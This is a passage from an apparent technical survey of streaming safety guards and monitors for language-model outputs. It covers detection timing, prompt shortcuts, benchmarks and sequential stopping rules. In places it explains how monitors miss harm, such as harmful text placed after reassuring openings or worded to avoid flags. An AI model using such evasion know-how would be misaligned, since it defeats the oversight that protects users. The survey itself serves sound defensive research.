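Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words. The first 18% of a response that long is about 75 words, which is enough for a password or the first steps of a procedure. These responses average about 21 sentences, and 46% of the sentences are labeled harmful. If the harmful sentences were scattered at random, about 71% of the responses would have one in the first two sentences, or roughly the first 10% of the text. The monitor stopped about half of the responses by that point. So most of its early stops may simply detect harm that is already there, and some may be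 late.

*PGuard*'s figure of 86.3% also leaves out the unsafe responses that the guard missed. If the guard detected 80% of unsafe responses, for example, it would have flagged only 69% of all unsafe responses within the first 10% of tokens. The timing analysis used a score at every token, while the accuracy tests used one score every ten tokens. Checking more often lets the guard flag harmful responses earlier but gives it more chances to stop a harmless one, so the guard may be less accurate when it checks every token than the accuracy tests suggest.

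Counting sentences is a little better, since it gives an idea of how much a user has read. Yu and colleagues report that their guard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences. But a sentence count still doesn't measure how far the flag is from where the harm begins. Early flags are easy to achieve when the harm is there from the start, and Lenin and colleagues point out that nearly every harmful response in typical datasets is harmful from its first token.

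### A second check before stopping

Streaming guards can block harmless text and still miss many attacks. In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a guard that stops a text about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose". They also tested guards on disguised requests whose harmful purpose is hard to see in individual words. With GPT-4o writing the responses and Qwen's smallest streaming guard checking them, 28.37% of sensitive but harmless requests were wrongly refused, and 17.18% of attacks succeeded. With Qwen's full-response guard of the same size, wrongful refusals were lower, at 17.09%, but more attacks succeeded, at 30.27%.

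FreoStream adds a second check that runs only after the streaming guard flags a token. The same base model, with a small trained add-on, first writes a summary of how the response will probably continue. It then reasons about the text so far and this summary, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the response only if this verdict is also "unsafe".

Wrongful refusals fell from 28.37% to 7.20%, and successful attacks from 17.18% to 12.51%. The second check accounts for the drop in wrongful refusals, which went back up to 28.71% without it. The drop in successful attacks comes from a change in how Wang and colleagues trained the streaming guard, and without that change the rate was 17.10%. The second check can only cancel flags, so it can't catch attacks the guard missed, and adding it raised the attack rate slightly, from 12.03% to 12.51%.

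The model keeps writing while the second check runs. Wang and colleagues found that the total running time stayed close to that of the original guard, but this doesn't measure how much harmful text appears before the second verdict. The delay may be acceptable if the model quotes something hateful and is likely to criticize it next, but not if it reveals a working password, unless the system holds the text back until the check finishes.

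### Predicting an answer from unfinished reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. If a classifier could predict from this text that the answer will be harmful, the operator could stop the model before it starts answering. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested this kind of prediction on five open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

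The researchers gave the models harmful requests from three standard benchmarks and split each chain of thought into sentences. They cut it off after each sentence in turn and had the model write an answer from that point. An automatic judge labeled every answer as safe or unsafe. They also recorded the model's internal activations at the end of each sentence and trained a probe to predict the label from them. The probe compresses the activations to 50 numbers and applies logistic regression, the same kind of weighted sum that most streaming guards use for their final score.

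The table shows results for one 7B model when the classifiers were given the complete chain of thought. F1 here measures how well they identify *safe* answers, which were the minority, so these scores aren't comparable with the guards' F1 scores above.

| Classifier | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, trained on the text | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
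| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Benchmark's own harm classifier | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Probe on activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The text of the reasoning can be misleading. In one example, the reasoning includes a decision to refuse a request because it is illegal, but the model then answers it anyway. Seven computer science graduate students who judged a sample of 60 cases did worse than the probe. The students who had studied 100 labeled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

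The probe could also make predictions before the reasoning was complete. From the activations after 20 sentences, it could predict the safety of an answer that the model wrote up to 50 sentences later. Every request in the experiment was harmful, so the probe couldn't succeed merely by telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as a classifier can in many streaming tests. But it could still have learned which harmful requests a particular model tends to refuse.

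The probe's advantage over text classifiers is less clear for other models. It still had the highest F1 on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. But a text classifier that checked the reasoning paragraph by paragraph had a slightly higher AUPRC on one (53.2 against 52.7) and a clearly higher AUPRC on the other (61.1 against 54.2). The probe's lead on these models therefore depends partly on where the threshold is set.

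If a product shows the chain of thought to users, the reasoning can do harm, so a guard has to check it too. This seems harder than checking answers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests Qwen's guard on 569 responses that include reasoning, which is often long and loosely organized. The guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of them.

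## Do early detectors judge the response or the prompt?

A guard that stops a harmful response at its third token has processed almost none of it. It may have detected a harmful request, or it may have predicted the rest of the response from a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is how". Either method would make the guard look fast and accurate on most tests, even if it couldn't distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless answer to the same question. Lenin and colleagues describe judging the prompt instead of the response as a shortcut, and they found it in their own guard.

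### Most harmful responses are harmful from the start

A guard that judged only the prompt would flag a harmful response visibly too early if the response opened with harmless text, but harmful responses rarely do. In QwenGuardTest, the test set behind the timing results in the previous section, 91% of the responses turn harmful in their first sentence. Any flag by the end of that sentence counts as on time, so a program that flagged every response at its first token would always be on time. The false-alarm test of Kavumba and colleagues would expose such a program, but a guard that recognized truly harmful requests well might pass both tests without reading the responses.

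In training data, too, most unsafe responses are harmful from the start. Lenin and colleagues first trained their guard on 478,532 responses, of which 144,721 are unsafe. Only 3,122 of the unsafe ones, or 2.2%, contain any safe text before the harm. Many of the unsafe responses came from models with reduced safety training, which tend to start answering immediately. The target is 1 for every token in a response that is harmful from the start and 0 for every token in a harmless response. Because the correct score almost never changes partway through, a guard can learn to choose a score at the start and keep it.

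Four of the five classifiers that Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned reached more than half of their final AUPRC from the prompt alone. Fine-tuning raised their prompt-only AUPRC from 0.04–0.30 to 0.38–0.51. The researchers trained them on prompts and responses together, so the classifiers learned to use clues in the prompt, although no one intended this.

A classifier that sees only the prompt must give every answer to that prompt the same verdict, which limits its accuracy when some answers are harmful and others are not. When seven models answered the same 6,000 prompts, at least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of them, but all seven did so for only 18. A classifier that flagged every answer to exactly those 509 prompts would catch all 1,535 harmful answers but also flag about 2,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 43%. Flagging every answer to a prompt labeled malicious would be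 far less precise, since at least 93% of those answers were safe.

A guard's F1 on whole responses doesn't show whether it can judge text as it arrives. Zibakhsh and colleagues trained one version of their guard with labels only at the end of each prompt and response, and another that also had labels at 128 more positions in each response. Both scored an F1 of about 81.5 on whole responses. When the two versions ran as streaming guards with a 5% limit on false alarms, the one trained only on final labels detected 19.9% of harmful responses and the other detected 83.5%.

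### One prompt, two responses

Lenin and colleagues tested for the shortcut with 332 matched pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but only one turns harmful partway through. A guard handles a pair correctly if it flags only the harmful response. The table shows results for their base guard, which was trained on the first corpus.

| Responses flagged | Pairs | Share |
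|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful one | 46 | 13.9% |
| Both | 152 | 45.8% |
| Neither | 134 | 40.4% |
| Only the harmless one | 0 | 0% |

The guard gave both responses the same verdict in 286 of the 332 pairs. It flagged 60% of the harmful responses but also 46% of the harmless ones. Its median first flag on the harmful responses came 40 tokens before the harmful text began, so that text can't have triggered at least half of those flags.

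Lenin and colleagues see a further sign of the shortcut in the last row of the table, which shows that the guard got no pairs backwards. They expect a guard that reads the responses to do so now and then. This argument is weak, because a perfect guard would never get a pair backwards either, and a guard that reacted to irrelevant details would do so about as often as it got one right. The count of 46 right to 0 backwards suggests that when the response did change the verdict, it changed it in the right direction, but this happened in too few pairs.

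The timing of false alarms on ordinary benchmarks is better evidence. In an intermediate version of the guard, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens of the response. After one token, the score was 0.59 on harmless responses that the guard later flagged and 0.24 on those it didn't. Nearly all of that difference must come from the prompt, since the guard had processed only one token of the response.

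A guard may also raise a false alarm over a word such as "shoot" in a text about photography, or over a legitimate text that comes close to violating the policy, such as an explanation of a software exploit for people who need to fix it. Training on more harmless text about sensitive topics can help with these errors. According to Lenin and colleagues, it doesn't fix false alarms caused by the prompt, because the guard must also be trained on a harmful response to the same prompt.

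### Training on counterfactual responses

To correct the shortcut, Lenin and colleagues built a second corpus of 106,043 responses, about half of them harmful. They collected the guard's errors, removed those caused by wrong labels or policy differences, and sorted the rest into types, such as harmless responses flagged because of the prompt and missed harmful responses that refuse at first and then comply. They then generated new responses for each type. Every harmless response is paired with a harmful one that answers the same prompt in similar words and at a similar length. In 51.2% of the harmful responses, safe text comes before the harm, compared with 2.2% in the first corpus.

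Two earlier attempts had shown why the twins need to match so closely. In one, the researchers relabeled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding harmful counterparts. The false-alarm rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points, apparently because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. In the other, different models wrote the harmful and harmless twins. The guard's share of correctly handled pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this gap to writing style, since the guard could pass the matched-pair test by recognizing which model had written each twin. In the final corpus, the same model writes both twins.

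Training on the new corpus alone made the guard worse on the benchmarks, with F1 falling from 72.8 to 69.1 in one round. The guard relied less on the prompt, but its scores bunched together, so no single threshold separated harmful from harmless responses as well as before. The researchers therefore averaged the weights of the base guard and the corrected guard, and released the result as HaloGuard 2.0. The table compares HaloGuard 2.0 with the base guard on six benchmarks with 12,347 responses in total. F1 is averaged over the benchmarks, and the other figures are calculated from all the responses pooled together.

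| | Base guard | Released guard |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| Precision | 74.0% | 84.1% |
| Recall | 69.8% | 80.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 23.0% | 14.3% |

False alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. F1 rose most on XSTest (by 17.4 points) and WildGuardTest (by 13.0), where most responses are harmless answers to prompts that sound harmful. A guard that had learned to rely less on the prompt would improve most on such data. The released guard, with 0.8 billion parameters, matches the average score of Qwen's full-response guards with 4 and 8 billion parameters (83.6%) and beats Qwen's best streaming guard (81.0%). Its average is high because of large leads on two benchmarks, and it trails the best guard on each of the other four.

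These gains probably overstate how well the guard would do on new data, because the second corpus was based partly on errors from the same six benchmarks. The researchers kept copies and near-copies of test items out of the corpus, but it still targets the kinds of mistakes these benchmarks bring out. They also chose the guard's thresholds on the benchmarks. When they chose thresholds on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half, F1 was 83.3%, so choosing thresholds on the benchmarks made little difference, but this check doesn't cover the choice of training data.

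It is also unclear how much of the shortcut remains. Lenin and colleagues give no matched-pair result for the released guard, and they acknowledge that averaging undoes part of the correction. In a separate comparison, using the corrected guard alone instead of the equal average raised recall on responses that turn harmful partway from 47.6% to 72.6%, but lowered benchmark F1 from 81.0% to 76.3%. Benchmarks whose harmful responses are nearly all harmful from the start barely reflect that gain in recall, so an operator who worries about harm that starts late might reasonably prefer the guard with the lower F1.

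The correction did little or nothing to reduce some error rates. On WildGuardTest, the released guard misses 30.1% of harmful responses, slightly more than the base guard's 28.7%. On Aegis 2.0, the share of harmful responses missed fell from 23.9% to 7.9%, but the released guard still flags 27.0% of harmless responses, down from 27.7%.

Lenin and colleagues applied the same method to a guard for 17 languages, and its F1 rose from 64.9% to 83.1%. This result is weaker evidence about the shortcut, because the guard's main training set labels every harmful response as harmful from its first token. Most of the gain came from a 76% drop in missed harmful responses, but the guard still misses 22.2% of them in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English.

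### Six tiers of difficulty

SingStreamBench, the benchmark from the *SingProbe Technical Report*, tests for several shortcuts at once. Its builders took prompts and responses from existing datasets, kept those whose labels three judge models all accepted, and varied them in six tiers:

| Tier | Prompt | Response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | Ordinary performance |
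| 1 | Harmful | Refusal | Does a harmful prompt alone set off the guard? |
| 2 | Original | Safe opening with a safe continuation | Does the opening alone set it off? |
| 3 | Original | Background or a disclaimer, then harmful text | Does a harmless lead-in delay detection? |
| 4 | Background text added before the original | Original harmful response | Does a longer prompt confuse the guard? |
| 5 | One harmful question among harmless ones | Safe text, then harmful text | Can it cope with a complex prompt and a late onset together? |

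The core benchmark has 210 hand-checked examples, and a larger version has 2,428. The next table compares token-level AUC on both versions with AUC on FineHarm. Qwen's guard is the 8-billion-parameter version, with "controversial" text counted as unsafe.

| Guard | SingStreamBench | Larger version | FineHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.868 | 0.845 | 0.955 |
| Probe trained with equal weights | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.947 |
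| SingProbe | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.955 |

Qwen's guard and SingProbe score the same on FineHarm, but they are 0.09 apart on SingStreamBench.

The position of the onset can have a large effect on this measure. For example, a guard might correctly predict which responses will turn out harmful and give every token in them the same high score, starting with the first. In this example, half of the responses are harmful and all responses have the same length. If the harm always starts at the first token, the guard's AUC is 1. If it always starts halfway through, one third of the harmless tokens are in harmful responses and tie with the harmful ones. Ties count half, so the AUC is 2/3 + 1/6, or about 0.83, even though the guard has classified every response correctly.

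The lower score of Qwen's guard on SingStreamBench therefore fits the objection that it reacts to the prompt or the opening of the response. But the published averages combine all six tiers, so they don't show which tier caused the drop. Zibakhsh and colleagues also point out that the model that located the onsets in SingStreamBench helped label SingProbe's training data, which may favor any probe trained on those data. Even the probe with equal weights, whose training copies the final label to every token, beats Qwen's guard by 0.05. The probes may also do better because the SingProbe team's training set pairs harmful prompts with both harmful responses and refusals, which discourages judging a response by its prompt.

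FineHarm's noisy word labels are also a problem, because a high score partly measures agreement with the rule that produced the labels. SingStreamBench's labels avoid this, but they locate the start of harm only to the nearest sentence. People disagree even about whether whole responses are harmful. When two annotators labeled the same 1,050 exchanges for Mishra and colleagues, one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103.

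### Flags before the onset

The human-marked onsets in *NExT-Guard*, mentioned in the first section, also suggest that trained guards fire too early. *NExT-Guard* selected responses in which the harmful passage was easy to locate. Qwen's 8B guard and the 7B monitor of Li and colleagues fired near the start of the response much more often than the harm began there. The flags from *NExT-Guard*'s own method closely followed the human-marked onsets.

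The prompt doesn't explain all of these early flags. In some of the examples, Qwen's guard fired too soon even when it was given only the response, which fits the researchers' view that the guard reacts to single words. The comparison has two limits, though. The two distributions of positions could match even if a guard fired too early on some responses and too late on others. Also, waiting for explicit harm works best on responses whose harmful passage is easy to locate.

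This seems to contradict the result of Zibakhsh and colleagues, in which a smaller Qwen guard typically fired 7 tokens *after* the onset, but the two studies used different thresholds and model sizes and appear to define the onset differently. QwenGuardTest marks the first harmful sentence, while *NExT-Guard*'s annotators marked the explicitly harmful words. In the sentence "The customer chose the password tulip42," a flag at "password" comes four words after the sentence begins and one word before the harm. Kavumba and colleagues measure from the end of the sentence because its opening words are usually neutral, so a flag isn't counted as late before any harm has appeared.

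### When an early flag is right

As the first section noted, a flag before the onset can be right if the guard's task is to forecast harm. Such a guard should use the prompt, since discarding information can't improve a forecast. Lenin and colleagues also give their guard the prompt, because "Sure, here is the recipe" could introduce a recipe for soup or for poison.

Some false alarms are also unavoidable when a guard decides early. Wang and colleagues attribute wrongful refusals on sensitive topics partly to the text that the guard hasn't seen yet. Suppose that 90 of 100 responses with a certain prompt and opening become harmful. A guard that flags them all at that point makes 10 false alarms, which may be acceptable for catching the other 90 early. But the guard would fail a matched pair with that opening, because it would flag both the harmful response and the harmless one. Matched pairs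 show whether a guard distinguishes responses, but they don't measure how common each kind is in practice.

The SingProbe team's experiments partly support this reply. Its probe gave higher scores to safe openings that the model later continued harmfully than to those it continued safely. But 350 of the 500 openings came from harmful responses and 150 from safe ones, so the probe may have done this partly by recognizing the prompts. A smaller experiment used 16 prompts with safe openings that the model had continued both safely and unsafely. For each opening, the team sampled 24 continuations of 64 tokens, scored them, and had the model finish each one eight times. About 76% of the finished responses were unsafe. When the team removed the highest-scoring half of the continuations, the unsafe rate among the rest fell to 53%.

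It follows that about 99% of the responses in the removed half were unsafe, so the probe ranked them very well. It can't have relied on the prompt alone, because a score based only on the prompt would have been the same for all 24 continuations of an opening. But a rate so close to 100% suggests that many of the removed continuations had already turned harmful within their 64 tokens, and that in those cases the probe was detecting harm rather than forecasting it.

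Relying on the prompt is also less useful when a service screens prompts before the model answers, as many do. The requests that look most harmful then never reach the streaming guard, and the harmful responses that remain come disproportionately from prompts that looked harmless. The training data used by Kavumba and colleagues may make this worse. All the harmful responses in it came from harmful prompts, so they sampled possible endings only for those prompts, and their guard had no examples of a harmless request that leads to a harmful answer. Lenin and colleagues describe one such request, a question about pesticide toxicity where the answer becomes harmful after several paragraphs.

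### Telling a forecast from a shortcut

A simple way to test a guard meant to detect existing harm is to insert harmless text before the harmful passage, as in tier 3 of SingStreamBench. If the inserted text is 50 tokens long, the first flag should come about 50 tokens later. If the flag doesn't move, the guard is reacting to the prompt. A refusal in response to a harmful prompt, as in tier 1, tests for the same fault, and no one has to locate where harm begins.

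Forecasts need a different test, because a good forecaster may also flag a response before the harm appears. One option is to have the model in use continue many prefixes several times each, then compare the guard's scores with the share of continuations that are harmful. Among prefixes with a score of 0.8, about 80% of the continuations should be harmful.

A guard can pass this test without reading the response. Suppose 40 of 100 responses to a prompt are harmful. Fifty of the responses open with a refusal, and 2 of those turn harmful later. The other 50 open by complying, and 38 of those turn harmful. A guard that scores every response 0.4 matches the overall rate of harm, but its mean squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A guard that also reads the opening would score the refusals 0.04 and the others 0.76, which reduces the error to about 0.11. Testers can see this difference only if they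 compare responses to the same prompt.

The same approach can show whether a guard relies on a compliant first sentence. Two responses with the same prompt and opening must get the same score until they diverge, however good the guard is, so testers need to compare the scores after that point. If the opening "Here is how to get into your neighbor's Wi-Fi" continues with advice to ask the neighbor for the guest password, the score should fall. If it continues with instructions for breaking in, the score should rise. Testers therefore have to record the guard's score at every token, including tokens after the first flag.

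## When should a detector stop waiting and decide?

A guard's scores at each token show how the evidence builds up, but an operator still needs a rule for when that evidence is strong enough to stop a response. Waiting for more text usually makes the decision more accurate, but in the meantime either the user waits too or unchecked text reaches the screen. Statisticians solved a simple version of this problem in the 1940s for factory inspectors, who test goods one at a time and want to accept or reject a batch as soon as they can.

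### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test in which the inspector, after each observation, either reaches a decision or takes another observation. To apply it to a guard, suppose that a classifier looks at each sentence of a response separately and marks it "suspicious" or "clear". It marks 60% of the sentences in harmful responses as suspicious and 10% of those in harmless ones. A suspicious sentence is then 0.6/0.1 = 6 times as likely if the response is harmful, and a clear one is 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 times as likely. If the marks are independent, the guard can multiply these ratios or, more conveniently, add their natural logarithms:

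L_t = L_(t−1) + log(P(mark t | harmful) / P(mark t | harmless))

A suspicious sentence adds 1.79 to the total and a clear one subtracts 0.81. The guard flags the response if the total reaches an upper threshold a, accepts it as harmless if the total falls to a lower threshold b, and otherwise reads another sentence.

The thresholds follow from the error rates that the operator will tolerate. Let α be the false-alarm rate and β the miss rate. Every sequence of marks that ends at the upper threshold is at least e^a times as likely for a harmful response as for a harmless one. Adding up all these sequences gives 1 − β ≥ e^a × α. The same argument at the lower threshold gives β ≤ e^b × (1 − α). Treating both as equalities gives Wald's thresholds:

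a = log((1 − β) / α)

b = log(β / (1 − α))

For a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, a is log(0.95/0.01) = 4.55 and b is log(0.05/0.99) = −2.99. These values are approximate because the total usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing on it.

| Marks | Running total | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious, suspicious, suspicious | 1.79, 3.58, 5.38 | Flag |
| Suspicious, clear, suspicious, suspicious | 1.79, 0.98, 2.77, 4.56 | Flag |
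| Clear, clear, clear, clear | −0.81, −1.62, −2.43, −3.24 | Accept |

In this example, the test needs about six sentences on average, whether the response is harmful or not. A test that always reads the same number of sentences would need 13 to keep both error rates within the limits. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

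### Where text breaks the assumptions

Wald's test assumes that a batch is good or bad throughout, but a response can turn harmful partway. After four clear sentences, the guard in the example accepts the response and stops reading, even if the fifth sentence starts a forbidden procedure. Without the lower threshold, the guard would keep reading, but after ten clear sentences the total would be −8.11, and it would take eight suspicious sentences in a row to reach the upper threshold of 4.55.

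Quality control has a remedy for this, the CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It resets the total to zero whenever the total would become negative:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log ratio of mark t)

Three suspicious sentences in a row now always trigger a flag, however much harmless text comes before them. But the 1% limit on false alarms no longer holds, because the detector will flag any harmless text that goes on long enough.

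The order of the evidence matters even more when someone is trying to evade the classifier. If they can influence the response, they may be able to make it open with reassuring text or use wording that the classifier rarely flags. Neither the 60% in the example nor the 5% miss rate would then apply.

The marks are also not independent. If the word "overdose" makes three sentences in a row suspicious, the test counts one piece of evidence three times. Scores at neighboring tokens overlap even more. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) identifies two differences between generated language and the classical setting, complex dependencies and unknown distributions.

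Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, handle the dependence by comparing whole sequences of scores. They monitor AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and want to stop runs that are going to fail. After each step they calculate

M_t = P(scores 1 to t | run fails) / P(scores 1 to t | run succeeds)

This ratio doesn't require independent scores. For runs that succeed, it is a martingale that starts at 1. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains such quantities as the money held by a gambler who starts with one unit and plays a fair game. The chance that this money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality. For a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the threshold is therefore 100. Its logarithm, 4.61, is only slightly above Wald's 4.55, but the 1% limit now holds for dependent scores, runs of any length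 and any number of checks.

Nobody knows the two probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio with a small classifier for each step. An estimated ratio no longer has an exact guarantee, so they also offer a threshold based on data. They record the peak value of M_t in each of a set of successful runs and place the threshold above nearly all of these peaks. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, they need at least 299 successful runs.

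### The cost of repeated looks

Taking the peak of each run matters because a guard that checks often has many chances to raise a false alarm. If a guard makes 20 independent checks of a harmless response, each with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. The typical response in Yu and colleagues' latency tests has 160 tokens in 16 sentence-like chunks. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 7.7% if the guard checked every chunk and 55% if it checked every token.

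Real checks overlap, so the true figures are lower. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* describes a simulation of researchers who repeatedly test their data as it comes in and stop when the result is significant at the 5% level. With 100 looks, 37.6% of studies produced a false positive, compared with the 99.4% expected if the looks were independent. A guard that rereads a growing prefix is in a similar position, since it has already read most of the text at each check.

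An operator doesn't need to know how much the checks overlap if the threshold comes from complete runs of the guard. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, run a monitor on a set of harmless responses and count a response as flagged if it is flagged at any step. They then choose the most sensitive threshold for which

(number flagged + 1) / (number of responses + 1) ≤ false-alarm limit

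With 999 harmless responses and a 1% limit on false alarms, the monitor may flag at most nine of them. The false-alarm rate on future responses is then at most 1% on average, if they come from the same source as the 999. A new attack or a change of model can break that condition. The same method can limit misses instead, but a single threshold can't guarantee both rates, so the operator has to choose which one to limit.

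Schirmer and colleagues compared this simple rule with the sequential test of Sadhuka and colleagues, using the same scores for both. On wrong solutions to math problems, the sequential test detected somewhat more errors, but the single threshold raised its alarms much earlier, about halfway through the solution. The threshold was also earlier on harmful conversations. Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite on six datasets of agent runs, where their test ended failing runs sooner than a threshold on the raw score did. Neither rule is clearly better, and the quality of the score seems to matter more than the choice of rule. With the monitor Li and colleagues trained on FineHarm, the rules caught nearly all harmful responses in that dataset. With Llama Guard, which wasn't trained for partial text, they caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in another dataset.

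*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) points out that when the schedule of checks is known in advance, a test designed for that schedule can detect more real effects at the same false-alarm rate than a test whose guarantee holds for any number of checks. Responses have a maximum length, so an operator who checks at fixed intervals knows the largest possible number of checks and may not need the stronger guarantee.

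### Putting a price on delay

Wald's test keeps the number of observations low, but it doesn't weigh the cost of another observation against the cost of an error. Research on early classification of time series does this explicitly. A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a heartbeat or a household's power use, and the task is to name its class before it is complete. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, write the cost of deciding at time t as

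cost = C_m(predicted class | true class) + C_d(t)

C_m is the cost of a wrong classification and C_d is the cost of the delay. The best method has the lowest average cost. Researchers often set C_m to 1 for every error and let C_d grow steadily, but Renault and colleagues note that in many applications some errors are more costly than others, and that the cost of delay can grow exponentially.

Some studies instead combine accuracy and earliness into a single score, the harmonic mean:

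score = 2 × accuracy × (1 − share read) / (accuracy + 1 − share read)

A method that is right 90% of the time after reading half of each series scores 0.64. One that is right 70% of the time after reading 30% scores 0.70, even though it makes three times as many errors. This score would suit a guard only if its operator valued speed that highly.

Whether a guard should wait depends on how much loss the delay causes. In the chemistry example from the second section, 20 of 100 responses turned out harmful, a false alarm counted as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 5, and waiting for the next words cut the total loss from 80 to 30. That calculation assumed the delay itself caused no loss. If the guard holds the text back and the delay causes each of the 100 readers a loss of d, the total loss with waiting is 30 + 100d, so waiting is better only if d is below 0.5. If the guard shows the text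 while it waits, the delay does harm only in the 20 harmful responses. Waiting is then better as long as the extra words add a loss of less than 2.5 in each, which is half the loss from a miss.

*Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends* (2026), a study of meltwater lakes on glaciers, sorts methods for deciding when to stop into four families. Some add a stopping rule to an ordinary classifier. One of these, TEASER, decides once a fixed number of consecutive predictions agree, much like the Qwen Team's rule of two flagged tokens. Others directly minimize a combined penalty for errors and delay, learn the classifier and the stopping rule together, or set thresholds that limit the accuracy lost by stopping early. Renault and colleagues also distinguish short-sighted methods, which use only the current evidence, from those that estimate whether waiting would lower the penalty.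 In the chemistry example, a method of the second kind would wait because the next phrase is likely to be informative.

### "Cat" and "catalog"

Wu, Der and Keogh (2021), in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, doubt that any published early classification method could work outside the laboratory, because harmless sequences often start the same way as the target. A system trained to recognize the spoken words "cat" and "dog" from their first sounds would raise six false alarms on the sentence "It was said that Cathy's dogmatic catechism dogmatized catholic doggery." The system could withdraw each alarm a moment later, but the purpose of early classification is to act immediately. Wu and colleagues argue that a system that waits until it is sure is doing ordinary classification.

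They describe three versions of the problem, each of which has a counterpart in guards:

- The target may be the beginning of something longer and harmless, as "cat" is of "catalog". A harmful and a harmless response can share an opening in the same way.
- The target may consist of parts that are common on their own, as "lightweight" contains "light". The word "overdose" appears in advice on preventing overdoses as well as in harmful text.
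- Two things with different meanings may look identical, as "flower" and "flour" sound identical. The router advice in the first section is a similar case.

Wu and colleagues also found faults in the data. Most standard datasets contain series of equal length that start at the same point in the event. Their builders also rescaled each complete series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which nobody can do before the series has ended. When Wu and colleagues shifted the test series in one dataset slightly up or down, the accuracy of six algorithms fell from 87–95% to 59–71%. In the same dataset, which Keogh had helped create, actors either draw a gun or point a finger, then rest their hand at their side for the last second or two. A method that ignores the end of the recording seems to decide early, but that part contains nothing that would help it decide. Similarly, a guard can seem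 to decide early in tests where harmful responses end with safety advice.

Wu and colleagues last consider a chemical plant that can prevent a $1,000 cleanup by taking a $200 precaution whenever an alarm sounds. They put the break-even point at one true alarm for every five false ones, but it is one for every four if the $200 spent on the true alarm is counted. When they hid the gun and pointing gestures in long stretches of random data, TEASER raised thousands of false alarms for every true one. The guard in the first section's base-rate example would also lose money at these prices, because its 5,945 flags would cost about $1.19 million and prevent $950,000 of damage.

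Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*, reply that a system trained on ambiguous examples learns to wait. If "cat" often turns into "cattle" in the training data, the system won't decide at "cat". How long it should wait depends on how much harm the delay does. Wu and colleagues had mocked a heart monitor that would alert a doctor 0.18 seconds earlier. Achenchabe and colleagues answer that such a short delay does almost no harm, so a good system would wait for the whole heartbeat. For a power company that has to start a plant before a peak in demand, half an hour can be critical. Achenchabe and colleagues accept that the rescaling biases some results and recommend leaving such datasets out of comparisons. Renault and colleagues later did much of what the critics had asked for, using explicit penalties, simple baselines and about thirty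 datasets that hadn't been rescaled.

The reply shows that ambiguous beginnings don't make early classification pointless. But a system learns to wait at "cat" only if its training data contain "cattle" and "catalog" about as often as real speech does. As earlier sections showed, the training data for guards rarely match real traffic this closely. Guards do have one advantage over a system that detects a word in continuous speech, which is that a response has a known first token, so the guard doesn't have to search an endless recording for where the pattern begins. That advantage disappears when harm starts late in a long response.

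### Stopping early in the network

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and "early exit" can also mean stopping before the last one. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) describes networks with small extra classifiers attached to intermediate layers. If one of these classifiers is confident enough, the network gives its answer there. This saves computation on text the network already has, whereas a streaming guard that stops early decides without waiting for more text to be generated.

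*SAFE-KD* (2026) presents a method of this kind for classifying images. At each exit j, it calculates an uncertainty score:

uncertainty_j = 1 − highest class probability at exit j

The network stops at the first exit where this score is at or below that exit's threshold. If the threshold is 0.1, for example, an image that the exit classifies with a probability of 0.93 leaves there. The researchers used labeled examples to set each threshold so that the expected share of errors among the images leaving at that exit is no higher than a chosen limit. As with the rule of Schirmer and colleagues, this holds only if new images come from the same source as the examples.

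*Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers* (2021) offers a weaker guarantee. It applies early exit to text classification and limits how often the early answer differs from the full network's, so the early answer can still be wrong when the full network is wrong. Confidence in early layers is also unreliable. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that language models were often overconfident in wrong answers at those layers, so it allowed exits only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

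Layer exits could reduce the compute a separate guard needs for each check, but they can't resolve an ambiguous opening, because every layer reads the same prefix. They are also poorly suited to probes. Cunningham and colleagues varied the number of layers their probe read, and it let through the fewest attacks, about 1.4%, when it read all of them.

### Checking once per sentence

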